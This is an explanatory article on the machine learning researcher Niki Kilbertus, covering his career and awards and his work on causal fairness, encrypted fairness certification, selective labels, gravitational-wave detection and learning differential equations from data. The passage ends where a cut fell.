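# Niki Kilbertus: career, collaborators and research

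## Education, appointments and awards

Niki Kilbertus is a machine learning researcher in Munich. He is a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and leads a group at Helmholtz AI, a platform for using AI in scientific research. He became known through his doctoral work on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who goes free before trial. Kilbertus and his co-authors argued that statistics on whom a system accepts and rejects are not enough to determine whether it discriminates, and that one also needs an account of what causes what. In its announcement *Leopoldina Prize for Niki Kilbertus*, Helmholtz Munich counts him among the pioneers of this causal approach to fairness. As his employer, it may be overstating his role, but the first of these papers dates from December 2017, when most fairness criteria were purely statistical, as he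 and his co-authors noted at the time. His group now works mainly on machine learning for science.

### What "causal" means in this work

Both halves of Kilbertus's career rest on a few ideas about cause and effect, which are easiest to introduce with a medical example. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) used one in a short film about Kilbertus. MCML is a research centre run by Munich's two large universities, TUM and LMU, and is one of six federally funded AI competence centres in Germany, according to TUM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. *From Physics Dreams to Algorithm Discovery* (2025), MCML's text accompanying the film, describes a kidney stone treatment that seems to work better than its rival, but that doctors mostly give to patients with smaller stones.

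MCML gives no figures, but statisticians have long used this example, and the usual numbers come from a British study. Charig and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, followed 1,052 patients. Of these, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation in which the surgeon reaches the kidney through a small puncture. Most of the rest had shockwave treatment, which is not part of the example. The researchers counted a treatment as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and the keyhole operation in 289 (83%).

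On those totals the keyhole operation looks better. Splitting the same patients by the size of their stones turns the result around, as the figures in *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) show:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% of 87 patients | 87% of 270 patients |
| Large stones | 73% of 263 patients | 69% of 80 patients |
| All patients | 78% of 350 patients | 83% of 350 patients |

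Open surgery does better than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, which are harder to clear by either method, while more than three quarters of the keyhole patients had small ones. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou and colleagues (2012) attributed the reversal to doctors who knew the size of the stones and gave the milder cases the milder operation, making it look more effective than it was.

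A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows say which quantities directly influence which others, makes the problem visible. Here it has three arrows:

- stone size → treatment
- stone size → success
- treatment → success

Only the last arrow matters to someone choosing an operation. Stone size is a confounder because it influences both the supposed cause (the treatment) and the supposed effect (success), so it can create or hide a correlation between them. The raw totals of 78% and 83% mix the effect of the operation with the effect of stone size.

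The patient wants to know the result of an intervention, which means setting a quantity to a chosen value from outside rather than observing the value it happens to take. If a hospital gave every patient the keyhole operation, stone size would still affect success but would no longer affect the treatment, so the first arrow would disappear and the other two would stay. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) works through the kidney-stone case this way, with one graph for the observed data and a second, "mutilated" graph for the intervention. Researchers write the success rate under an intervention as P(success | do(treatment)) to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional rate, P(success | treatment).

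The first rate can be worked out from the table. One takes the success rate for each stone size and weights it by how common that size is among all 700 patients, rather than among those who happened to get the treatment in question:

P(success | do(treatment)) = P(success | treatment, small) × P(small) + P(success | treatment, large) × P(large)

Small stones made up 51% of cases and large stones 49%. For open surgery this gives 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49, or about 83%. For the keyhole operation it gives 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49, or about 78%. These totals are the reverse of the raw ones. A hospital that trusted the raw figures and moved everyone to the keyhole operation would expect 83% and get roughly 78%.

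This sum is reliable only if the graph behind it is correct. If the doctors had also steered frail patients towards one of the operations, frailty would be a second confounder, and weighting by stone size would not remove its influence. The table alone would not be enough to detect this. A randomized trial avoids the problem because a coin toss decides who gets which operation, and no trait of the patient, recorded or not, can affect the toss. In the film text, MCML says that a true comparison needs such a trial. That is too strong if there is good reason to believe the graph, but otherwise about right. Much of Kilbertus's research concerns cases where a trial is impossible or unethical and the graph is open to doubt.

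### Regensburg, Harvard and Stanford

Kilbertus grew up in Austria and, according to MCML, wanted as a child to become a theoretical physicist and discover a law of nature. He studied mathematics and physics at the University of Regensburg from 2010 to 2016, earning bachelor's and master's degrees in both. The CV in Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Prof. Niki Kilbertus* also lists research stays at Harvard in 2014 and at Stanford in 2015 and 2016.

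His first research paper came out of this period, with one co-author at Harvard and another at MIT. In *Universal hydrodynamic flow in holographic planar shock collisions*, Chesler, Kilbertus and van der Schee (2015) simulated colliding sheets of energy, using a mathematical correspondence that turns a hard problem about very hot nuclear matter into a problem about gravity. They found that the fluid left behind soon flows in much the same way whatever the shape of the sheets. The sheets' thickness changes only how much energy the fluid holds and how widely it spreads. His master's thesis in physics dealt with gravitational waves from preheating, a short and violent phase that may have followed the rapid early expansion of the universe. His master's thesis in mathematics was a numerical study of causal fermion systems, a proposed foundation for physics. "Causal" here refers to which events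 in spacetime can affect one another and is unrelated to causal graphs like the one in the kidney-stone example.

In all three projects, he used numerical methods on a computer to study equations too hard to solve by hand. His later research on dynamical systems also involves differential equations. He wrote *Quod erat knobelandum*, a German book of mathematical problems, with Clara Löh and Stefan Krauss. Springer published it in 2016.

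### The doctorate and its supervisors

In October 2016 Kilbertus entered the Cambridge-Tübingen programme, a joint doctoral fellowship of the University of Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has a site in Tübingen, Germany. Microsoft provided funding for the fellowship. According to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group, he moved to Cambridge a year later as a member of Pembroke College. During his doctorate he interned at Google, DeepMind and Amazon. Cambridge awarded him the degree in 2020.

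Carl Rasmussen of Cambridge and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, almost certainly supervised Kilbertus's thesis jointly, with Adrian Weller of Cambridge as advisor. Both institutions that ran the programme list the three in these roles, the Cambridge group and the Max Planck institute, the latter on its page *Niki Kilbertus*. In the acknowledgments of the thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus also thanks Rasmussen and Schölkopf together for their trust "from day one". The title page names only Rasmussen as supervisor and Weller as advisor, which the thesis's submission to Cambridge would explain. Helmholtz Munich mentions only Schölkopf.

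Of the nine Kilbertus papers that the Cambridge group lists, Schölkopf co-authored four, Weller two and Rasmussen none. Weller also shaped the research by introducing Kilbertus to Matt Kusner, Ricardo Silva and Adrià Gascón, who became co-authors on several of the fairness papers. Moritz Hardt, already an established researcher on fairness in machine learning, guided Kilbertus through the first paper of his doctorate. The thesis is about automated decisions and the assumptions researchers make when they try to make such decisions fair.

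During his doctorate, Kilbertus also worked on topics other than fairness. He and Timothy Gebhard, another doctoral researcher, studied whether neural networks can find gravitational waves in detector data, which kept him connected to physics. With Jiri Hron and others, he began a series of papers on recommender systems, the software that picks what users of an online platform see next.

### Helmholtz Munich and TUM

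Kilbertus has led a research group at Helmholtz Munich since 2020. He joined as a Young Investigator Group leader, a post that gives a researcher an independent group soon after the doctorate. Helmholtz Munich is a biomedical research centre in the Helmholtz Association, a large network of publicly funded German research centres. Helmholtz AI serves the whole association and aims to bring machine learning into the other sciences.

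Kilbertus became a professor at TUM in 2021. The university had advertised the post in 2019 as *Tenure Track Assistant Professor in Ethics in Systems Design and Machine Learning*. TUM wanted someone to work on "data science and systems ethics" and the accountability of algorithms, within the computer science department but with a tie to the university's centre for technology and society. The six-year post had federal funding and led to a permanent associate professorship if the holder earned tenure. The new professor was due to start by October 2020, so the appointment came somewhat later than planned.

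Kilbertus received tenure in January 2025, well within the six years. TUM's profile of him, *Prof. Dr. Niki Kilbertus*, still lists him as an assistant professor, but it is out of date, and its newest publication is from 2021. Tenure would have made him an associate professor under the terms of the 2019 advertisement.

The name of the chair has also changed. TUM's current list of computer science professors, *Chairs and Professors*, places him under "AI for Scientific Modeling", and MCML's *Research Group Niki Kilbertus* page uses nearly the same wording. The old name appears in a May 2024 copy of the department's list, also titled *Chairs and Professors*, from Rost Lab, a bioinformatics group at TUM. TUM also used the old name in *Niki Kilbertus new member of Die Junge Akademie*, a news item about an event on 22 June 2024. The new name had appeared in the *List of Chairs and Professorships*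 of TUM's school of computation by December 2025, so the change came between late June 2024 and then.

TUM seems never to have announced the change or given a reason for it. The most likely explanation is that the name was changed to match Kilbertus's research, perhaps when he received tenure in the same period. Helmholtz Munich still uses the old title in a CV that lists a 2025 grant, so readers will continue to see both. Kilbertus has not entirely left the old subject, as MCML lists a paper he co-wrote on fairness in sequential decisions at a conference in June 2026.

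Kilbertus runs a single group across his two Munich posts. According to a September 2025 job advertisement, TUM and Helmholtz Munich's *PhD (f/m/x) in Machine Learning for Scientific Modeling*, every member belongs to both institutions and the group works on both campuses. He has also been a principal investigator (a senior researcher who heads a group) at MCML since at least June 2024, when MCML's *Leopoldina Prize for Young Scientists for Niki Kilbertus* (2024) described him as one.

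His collaborators in these years come increasingly from outside machine learning. He supervises doctoral students jointly with Fabian Theis, a computational biologist at Helmholtz Munich and TUM, and with the climate scientist Veronika Eyring. He often writes with Stefan Feuerriegel of LMU about estimating the effects of medical treatments. He and Stefan Bauer, a TUM professor who was already a co-author during Kilbertus's doctorate, are among the leaders of CausalNet, a project on causal methods funded by the federal research ministry.

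### Awards

Kilbertus received his earliest award in 2019, when the German Informatics Society named ten "AI Newcomers" as part of a science year of the federal research ministry. He was one of two winners in computer science. The organisers shortlisted thirty of more than a hundred young researchers who applied, and an open online vote with over 11,000 votes decided the winners (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2019). Of his awards, this is the weakest evidence of how other scientists rate him, because the vote depended on publicity and friends as well as on research.

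In 2024, Kilbertus was the only winner of the Leopoldina Prize for Young Scientists, awarded by Germany's national academy of sciences. The 5,000-euro prize goes to someone with "remarkable scientific achievements" who finished a doctorate no more than five years earlier. Candidates can come from any field and from abroad. The academy lists his field only as machine learning, while Helmholtz Munich and MCML both say the prize honoured his work on ethical machine learning.

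On 22 June 2024 he became a member of Die Junge Akademie, an academy for early-career researchers and artists. Its fifty members serve five-year terms and run interdisciplinary projects on subjects such as climate change and science communication. Membership carries no prize money. Candidates need an outstanding doctorate or artistic qualification, normally completed three to seven years earlier, at least one further piece of excellent work, and an interest in working with other fields. Existing members choose new ones in odd years, and the two parent academies, the Leopoldina and the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, choose them in even years, according to Die Junge Akademie's *Ten new members admitted to the Junge Akademie* (2024). The Leopoldina was therefore involved in both of his 2024 honours, so they should not count as two wholly independent judgements. A year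 later the European Research Council awarded him a Starting Grant for his project DYNAMICAUS, according to MCML's *Niki Kilbertus Receives Prestigious ERC Starting Grant* (2025).

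## Research on fair automated decisions: proofs and tests on data

Kilbertus built his thesis mainly on four fairness papers from 2017 to 2020. The first contains only proofs, two combine proofs with tests on data, and the other presents a method and tests it on two data sets. Papers from 2025 and 2026 return to problems that the thesis left open. All the tests use archived or simulated data, so none of this work shows how the methods would perform in a bank or a court.

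### Identical data, opposite verdicts

The first paper takes its main example from admissions at Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall, but they applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher. The numbers reverse much as they do in the kidney-stone example. The graph is different, though. Stone size influenced the treatment, whereas here the supposed cause, gender, influences department choice:

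- gender → department
- department → admission
- gender → admission

Whether the university discriminated depends partly on a moral judgement about the route from gender to admission through department choice. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, including Moritz Hardt, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, made that judgement an explicit part of the model. They call a variable "resolving" if we accept the way a protected attribute, such as sex or race, influences it. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, only the direct arrow from gender to admission counts as unresolved discrimination. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from certain subjects might not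 accept department choice as resolving, in which case the route through it counts too.

Their other definition starts from the opposite presumption and accepts any influence unless it runs through a proxy. A proxy is a variable that depends on the protected attribute and that, in our view, should not affect the decision. Suppose the Berkeley form also asks for a first name. Admissions are free of proxy discrimination based on names if setting the name to any value leaves the chances unchanged:

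P(admission | do(name = Anna)) = P(admission | do(name = Paul))

The central result is a proof that no statistical criterion can, in general, detect unresolved discrimination. The proof covers any criterion computed from the recorded attributes, features, outcomes and predictions, including equal acceptance rates and equal error rates. It adapts two scenarios from earlier work by Hardt and others. A is +1 or −1 for two equally large groups, Y is the outcome to predict, and X₁ and X₂ are recorded features.

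In the first scenario, group membership (A) influences X₁, X₁ alone determines the chance of a good outcome (Y), and X₂ is X₁ − A. In the second, group membership influences the outcome directly, the outcome influences X₂, and X₁ is X₂ + A. With suitable random noise, the two scenarios produce exactly the same data. In both, for example, 88% of the group with A = 1 have X₁ values scattered around 2, and the other 12% have values scattered around 0. The best possible score for predicting Y equals X₁ in both scenarios.

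Suppose that X₁ is resolving. In the first scenario, the group influences the score only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the second, the best score is the sum of group membership and X₂. This sum happens to equal X₁, but the group does not influence it only through X₁, so the same score on the same data is discriminatory.

This proves that such pairs exist, but not that they are common. The two scenarios match only because certain dependencies cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that data can settle the question under certain known conditions, but they argue that exact cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors.

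They also show how to remove proxy discrimination when all influences are linear. If a feature X rises by β for each unit of the proxy P, a predictor based on X − βP is free of proxy discrimination. This predictor needs the proxy as an input to subtract its effect. Deleting names from the forms is enough only if names have not affected anything else on them. Finding β is harder because the protected attribute may influence both P and X, in which case an ordinary regression gives the wrong value. The paper does not test any of this on data.

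A more basic objection is that sex and race cannot serve as causes in such a graph. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that these graphs treat sex as a trait that exists on its own and then produces effects such as department choice. In their view, many of the supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask what would happen if an applicant's sex changed and the arrows stayed the same.

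The 2017 paper offers a partial reply. It acknowledges that interventions on gender or race are "notoriously difficult to conceptualize" and impossible to carry out in a randomized trial, so it separates the attribute from its proxies, such as the name on an application form, which anyone can change. But this helps only with proxy discrimination. Defining unresolved discrimination still requires causal arrows that start at gender itself, as does defining counterfactual fairness, the criterion that Kilbertus studied next.

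### When the assumed graph is wrong

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Ricardo Silva and two others proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group. Its most obvious weakness is that someone has to supply the causal graph. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Philip Ball, Kusner, Adrian Weller and Silva examined how unfair a supposedly fair predictor becomes if the graph omits a confounder.

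Their first example uses data on US law students to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test. The assumed graph has arrows from race to earlier grades and the test score, and from earlier grades to the test score. The fair predictor uses only the differences between each student's actual scores and those the graph predicts given the student's race. If the graph is right, race has no influence on these differences.

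Suppose, however, that something unrecorded, such as the quality of a student's school, affects both scores. The leftovers are then correlated, and the fair predictor rests on wrong estimates. The data generally cannot show how strong the hidden influence is, so the method takes its strength as given and works out the damage:

1. Train the fair predictor on the assumed graph.
2. Choose a correlation between the leftovers and refit the graph with it.
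3. Use the refitted graph to work out each student's scores had the student belonged to another racial group.
4. Give these scores to the predictor and average the squared change in its predictions.

The result is zero if the original graph was correct. When more than two variables are confounded, the method uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination of correlations within a chosen limit.

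In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9 and faster near 1. The second test used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. The curve had a similar shape. In both tests, the fair predictor scored better at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without.

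That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the two kinds of predictor differently. They measured how much the fair predictor's predictions changed when a person's group changed, but for the ordinary predictors they measured the distance from the fair predictor's outputs, which could be large for reasons unrelated to race. They also suspect that the early jump came from a small error in the model and the late rise from numerical instability. The tests show that the calculation is possible, but they provide little evidence of how much confounding a fair predictor can tolerate in practice.

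The 2019 method also assumes that the arrows are correct. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Kilbertus's Munich group, drops that assumption. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops. The user lists the arrows that are certain and those that are impossible, and leaves the rest open. The method then searches all graphs that fit for the smallest and largest possible effect of one quantity on another. Checking each graph soon becomes impossible as variables are added, because the number of graphs grows so quickly. The search therefore treats the open arrows as adjustable numbers and improves them step by step. Its running time stayed almost constant as the number of graphs grew.

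In simulations the range contained the true effect in 97% to 100% of cases, but it was on average more than twice as wide as necessary. Padh and colleagues also tried the method on data from 747 children in a trial of specialist home visits for babies with low birth weight, using simulated test scores so that they knew the true effect. That effect was 4.7 points, and the method gave a range from 2.4 to 7.2. Each end of the range had a standard deviation of about 2, so the lower end was only a little more than one standard deviation above zero, and the data do not rule out an effect of zero.

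The 2019 paper addressed hidden confounders, but the 2025 method assumes there are none. Neither paper covers both kinds of error, and the 2025 paper contains no fairness example.

### Checking fairness on encrypted data

A company that wants to show it treats groups equally has to know who belongs to which group. But customers may not want to reveal their race or religion, and European data protection law restricts collecting such data. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues including Kusner, Weller, Krishna Gummadi and Michael Veale proposed a way around this problem.

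The solution uses secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. To hide a sensitive value z, each user picks a random number r and sends z − r to the company and r to a regulator. Neither recipient can learn anything about z from its number alone. The company and the regulator can then train a fair model together or certify an existing one, without the regulator seeing the model. After certification, the regulator also has a digital fingerprint of the model. A customer who suspects the company has since switched models can ask the regulator to check the decision against the certified one.

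A proof establishes the privacy guarantee, and experiments on a laptop provide evidence that the method is practical. The experiments used data on income (Adult), bank marketing (Bank), credit (German), police stops (SQF) and COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

| Data set | Training examples | Sensitive attributes | Time to certify | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
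| Adult | 16,384 | 1 | 0.80 s | 43 min |
| Bank | 32,768 | 1 | 0.83 s | 51 min |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 7 | 0.29 s | 7 min |
| German | 512 | 1 | 0.25 s | 1 min |
| SQF | 65,536 | 1 | 0.77 s | 111 min |

These times exclude some computation that the parties can do in advance. Training takes several orders of magnitude longer than without encryption, but a company trains a model rarely, and certification takes less than a second. Accuracy stayed within four percentage points of a standard, unencrypted method.

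The model struggled on COMPAS, where it had to balance seven sensitive attributes at once, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. It tended to give everyone a negative prediction. The privacy proof assumes that the company and the regulator do not collude and that both follow the protocol.

*Blind Justice* certifies a purely statistical criterion, that one group's acceptance rate is at least a set percentage of the other's. It follows from the 2017 paper that a certified model could still show unresolved discrimination, which the certificate would not detect.

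### Loans the bank never made

The last of the four papers, *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), is about where the training data come from. A bank finds out whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, a problem known as selective labels. The paper showed how this can keep a lender using a bad rule. Kilbertus wrote it with Gomez-Rodriguez, Isabel Valera, Krikamol Muandet and Schölkopf, and it appeared at a conference in 2020.

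In a simple example, a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 70% of whom would repay. The bank earns 0.4 on each repaid loan and loses 0.6 on each default, so lending is profitable if more than 60% repay. Lending to everyone would earn 700 × 0.4 − 300 × 0.6 = 100. If the bank wrongly believes that only half would repay, it rejects them all, earns nothing and never discovers its mistake.

If the bank instead approves 10% of applicants at random, about 70 people repay, bringing in 28, and about 30 default, costing 18, which leaves a profit of 10. Each approved applicant had a one-in-ten chance of approval, so each is counted ten times. The weighted estimate is therefore 100, the true value of lending to everyone. The same method works when applicants have different chances of approval, with each weighted according to their own chance, provided that nobody's chance is zero. The estimate becomes unreliable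 when the chances are very small. Its standard deviation is about 47 in this example, and would be about 150 if the bank approved only 1%.

The paper proves three things about this situation:

- A cut-off that looks best on data from an earlier, flawed cut-off can be worse than the best cut-off for the whole population.
- Repeated retraining may not help. If the bank starts too strict and each update accepts nobody whom the previous rule would have rejected, it never reaches the best rule. Software that changes its rule only after finding errors behaves this way once everyone it accepts repays.
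- A lender that gives every kind of applicant some chance can learn a rule as close to the best one as it likes.

In a simulation based on real US credit scores, lenders that started with a cut-off of 650 or more ended up with essentially useless rules, however much data they collected. More lenient starting points could lead to nearly optimal rules. Because rejecting good applicants at random may seem wasteful, Kilbertus and colleagues also designed a "semi-logistic" policy (a policy is a rule that gives each case a probability of approval). It approves everyone predicted to repay and makes random decisions only about the rest.

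They then tested their policies on the COMPAS data, which cover people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The simulated decision was whether to release someone, and the outcome was a new arrest within two years. The fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but after 100 of the 200 rounds the policies with some randomness had accumulated more benefit. These policies also released white and other defendants at more similar rates, even without a fairness requirement. The rates could be made equal, but this reduced the benefit.

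The proofs hold under their stated conditions. The experiment is weaker evidence because it treats the COMPAS records as complete and accurate, though the authors point out that these records probably suffer from selective labels too. Releasing defendants partly by chance also raises an ethical question that the paper leaves open.

### Uncertainty in repeated decisions

Kilbertus returned to this problem with colleagues in Munich, Cambridge, London and Duisburg-Essen. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026), presented at the FAccT conference in June, starts from the fact that lenders have less data on groups they used to exclude. Predictions about these groups are therefore less certain, and a cautious bank may keep rejecting them for that reason alone.

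The paper lists six sources of uncertainty. Three concern the set-up: which inequalities a decision-maker should correct, whether the data represent the population, and whether the features measure what they should. The other three arise from the model, individual predictions and the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Lee and colleagues studied the last three by simulating loan applications over ten quarters. The simulation let them build in known amounts of bias and see what rejected applicants would have done.

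They compared five methods. One used only a fixed cut-off. Three also approved some borderline applicants. One of these chose them at random, another by their estimated chance of repayment, and the third when the prediction was too uncertain to place them on one side of the cut-off. The fifth method approved no extra applicants but included the estimated outcomes of rejected applicants in the quantity it maximised.

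When the simulation contained bias in the repayment outcomes, the fifth method produced much smaller gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit. Without bias, it earned somewhat less than the others. The remaining four performed very similarly, which is surprising because exploration accounted for the difference in the earlier paper. The simulation may have been too short for exploration to help, since the advantage on COMPAS took 100 rounds to appear, or the band of borderline applicants may have been too narrow.

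It is also unclear why the fifth method works. Rejecting an applicant who would have repaid is a loss under the paper's definition of utility, but the training formula adds the profit that rejected applicants would have brought. That would make the model's estimates for rejected applicants more optimistic, which may be why the gap narrows.

Lee and colleagues describe their methods as illustrations, not as systems ready for use. They also warn that exploration can give two similar applicants different answers, which might breach European non-discrimination law.

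## Machine learning for science: benchmarks, simulations and the current programme

Kilbertus has a background in physics and returned to the subject in his research on scientific data, first with gravitational waves and later with differential equations. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, where the researchers know the right answer and can check a method against it. Benchmarks rank methods on a chosen set of test cases, and only the proofs establish limits that apply to every method.

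### Searching for gravitational waves

Pairs of black holes send out faint ripples in space called gravitational waves as they spiral together and merge. The standard way to find these waves in detector recordings is matched filtering, which compares the recording with a large bank of simulated signals and flags close matches. The computation required grows with the number of simulated signals and detectors. In *Convolutional neural networks*, Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019) examined whether a neural network could find the waves faster.

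They trained the network on 32,768 eight-second examples of real noise from the two American LIGO detectors, after adding a simulated signal from merging black holes to three quarters of them. The network analyses both detectors' recordings together and marks the times at which it detects a merger. It found about 89% of the signals in 16,384 new examples, with a false alarm every 19.5 minutes on average. The paper's conclusion gives 86% and 40 minutes, probably for a stricter setting. The network also found all ten real black-hole mergers in the first catalogue of detections. It missed the catalogue's only neutron-star merger, a type of signal that was not in its training data.

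At one false alarm every 19.5 minutes, or about 74 a day, almost every alarm would be false, because the detectors had recorded only ten black-hole mergers in two observing runs.

Gebhard and colleagues also had a more basic objection to replacing matched filtering. To claim a detection, physicists need to know how often noise alone would produce a match at least as strong. They estimate this by shifting one detector's recording against the other's by more than the time light takes to travel between them. A real wave reaches both detectors within that time, so any match in the shifted recordings must come from noise. The network's false alarm rate is an average over a test set, so it gives a loud signal and a faint one the same confidence. It also depends on how common signals are in the test data, and they are far rarer in real recordings. Physicists could apply time shifts to a network's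 scores too, but the statistical significance would then come from the shifts rather than the network.

The network was also easy to fool. Starting from pure noise, the researchers adjusted the input until the network reported a merger. Some of the resulting inputs looked nothing like a gravitational wave, including one that was flat for a quarter of a second around the supposed event. They concluded that such networks are useful for quickly flagging moments to check with established methods. *Hybrid algorithm combining matched filtering and convolutional neural networks* (2025) describes a later search method that also pairs a neural network with an established method.

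### ODEFormer: from measurements to an equation

A differential equation gives the rate at which quantities change, based on their current values. Physicists usually start with the equation and solve it to predict a trajectory, the course of the quantities over time. D'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues (2023) introduced ODEFormer, which instead takes a measured trajectory and produces an equation that could have generated it. Kilbertus was the senior author of the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.

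Suppose a measured population grows quickly and then levels off at 10. A good answer would be x′ = 0.5x − 0.05x², where x is the population and x′ its rate of growth. A scientist can read this equation and question each term, which is much harder with a neural network that only produces forecasts.

The training data are entirely artificial:

1. A program writes a random system of equations with one to six variables, using addition, multiplication, sines, squares and reciprocals.
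2. It picks a random starting point and calculates the solution at 50 to 200 moments in time.
3. It discards solutions that grow too large and most of those that quickly settle down.
4. It adds noise of up to 10% and deletes up to half of the points.
5. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, learns to translate the remaining points into the text of the original equations.

Given new measurements, the trained model generates 50 candidate equations. The software solves each from the measured starting point and keeps the one that best fits the data. This takes seconds, whereas most rival methods take minutes because they start a new search for every data set.

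The existing benchmark for this task contained only seven systems, so d'Ascoli and colleagues built ODEBench, which has 63 systems with one to four variables, mostly from a well-known textbook and Wikipedia. They counted an answer as accurate if its R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9. ODEFormer had the best average score on both benchmarks. PySR, a rival method, sometimes beat it on very clean data, but ODEFormer's lead grew as the data became noisier and sparser. Most of the rival methods first have to estimate rates of change from neighbouring measurements, and noise makes these estimates unreliable.

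Solving each equation from a new starting point was the more revealing test. Accuracy fell by about half for every method, so roughly half of the equations that fitted the original data were wrong. Although the benchmark is good evidence of how the methods rank, a close fit is weak evidence that an equation is correct, so d'Ascoli and colleagues recommend using ODEFormer to generate hypotheses for experiments to check. ODEFormer also needs measurements of every variable, and like its rivals it performed poorly on the benchmark's four chaotic systems.

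*Al-Khwarizmi* (2025), a system that also gives language models plots and descriptions of the data, soon surpassed it, finding 60% more equations with an R² above 0.99 on two benchmarks.

ODEFormer uses a single trajectory, and early attempts to combine its outputs from several trajectories were unconvincing. In 2025 Şahin, Kilbertus and Becker extended the approach to several trajectories of the same system. Extra trajectories help to average out noise and can resolve ambiguities that a single trajectory would leave, however precise the measurements.

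### When the data cannot decide

A small chemical example shows the problem. Suppose a substance C breaks down, and each unit of C yields one unit of A and two units of B. With suitable units of time, the equations are:

- A′ = C
- B′ = 2C
- C′ = −C

If the experiment starts with only C, there is always twice as much B as A, so 2A − B is zero. Someone could therefore replace the second equation with B′ = 2C + (2A − B) and predict the same measurements. But the two versions give different predictions for other experiments. If an experiment starts with only B, nothing happens under the true equations, while B gradually disappears under the altered ones.

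A single run is not enough, whatever the starting amounts. A + C and B − 2A stay constant during each run, so some combination of the two is zero throughout a given run and can be added to an equation without changing its fit to that run. Two runs are enough here, one starting with only C and one with only B.

The term for this is identifiability, meaning whether the available data, however plentiful, could determine the quantity sought. Mathematicians had shown that almost all linear systems, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables, are identifiable from one trajectory. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, point out that this result holds only if nearly every variable influences every other. Many real systems are sparse, with most possible influences missing. In the example, A and B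 influence nothing, and a linear system with two such variables is unidentifiable from any single trajectory.

The proof considers random systems of n variables in which each possible influence is missing with probability p. The chance that the system is unidentifiable is at least the chance that two or more variables influence nothing:

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − n pⁿ (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

For ten variables with 80% of influences missing, this comes to about 29%. Among large systems with n variables, the unidentifiable share rises sharply from almost none to almost all as the proportion of missing influences, p, passes 1 − ln(n)/n.

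The proof assumes perfect, continuous measurements of every variable. That makes the negative result stronger, because real data contain less information. It is less clear how many real systems exceed the threshold. Casolo and colleagues cite a network of 1,690 genes in the black cottonwood tree, which lacks 99.7% of the possible links, against a threshold of 99.6%. A network for the bacterium *E. coli* also exceeds its threshold. But such networks show which genes regulate which, not how fast each gene's product breaks down. If every product decays at its own rate, every variable influences at least itself, and the system is almost certainly identifiable in theory.

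Casolo and colleagues also tested two common methods on simulated systems with up to 50 variables, keeping only the results that fitted the data well. The sparser the true system, the more often the methods got the pattern of influences wrong. A model can therefore fit the data well and still get these influences wrong, in practice as well as in theory.

In a follow-up paper, *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) studied what one experiment can still reveal about a linear system that the experimenter can also influence from outside, for example by adding a substance. They proved that a sufficiently varied experiment determines how the system behaves in the states reachable from the starting point using the outside input, but reveals nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. If the system has n variables and the reachable states have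 k dimensions, n(n − k) numbers remain undetermined. In the chemical example, the run that starts with only C stays on a plane, so 3 × (3 − 2) = 3 numbers remain free. They correspond to adding any multiple of 2A − B to each of the three equations.

The simulation results are consistent with the proof. The researchers tried four standard methods on 270 simulated cases with ten variables each. Without noise, three of the methods recovered the reachable part almost exactly, even where they got the system as a whole wrong. The fourth, a neural network method, was less accurate throughout. In another simulation, one experiment could determine the whole system in 27% of cases when about a quarter of the variables started away from zero, and in essentially all cases when every variable did. An experimenter who can choose the starting point should therefore start as many variables as possible away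 from zero.

### Finding causes in random processes

The systems above follow fixed rules, but many real processes are also subject to random shocks. *Causal Discovery in Stochastic Processes with Signature Kernel Conditional Independence Tests* (Manten, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to recover the causal graph of such a process from repeated recordings.

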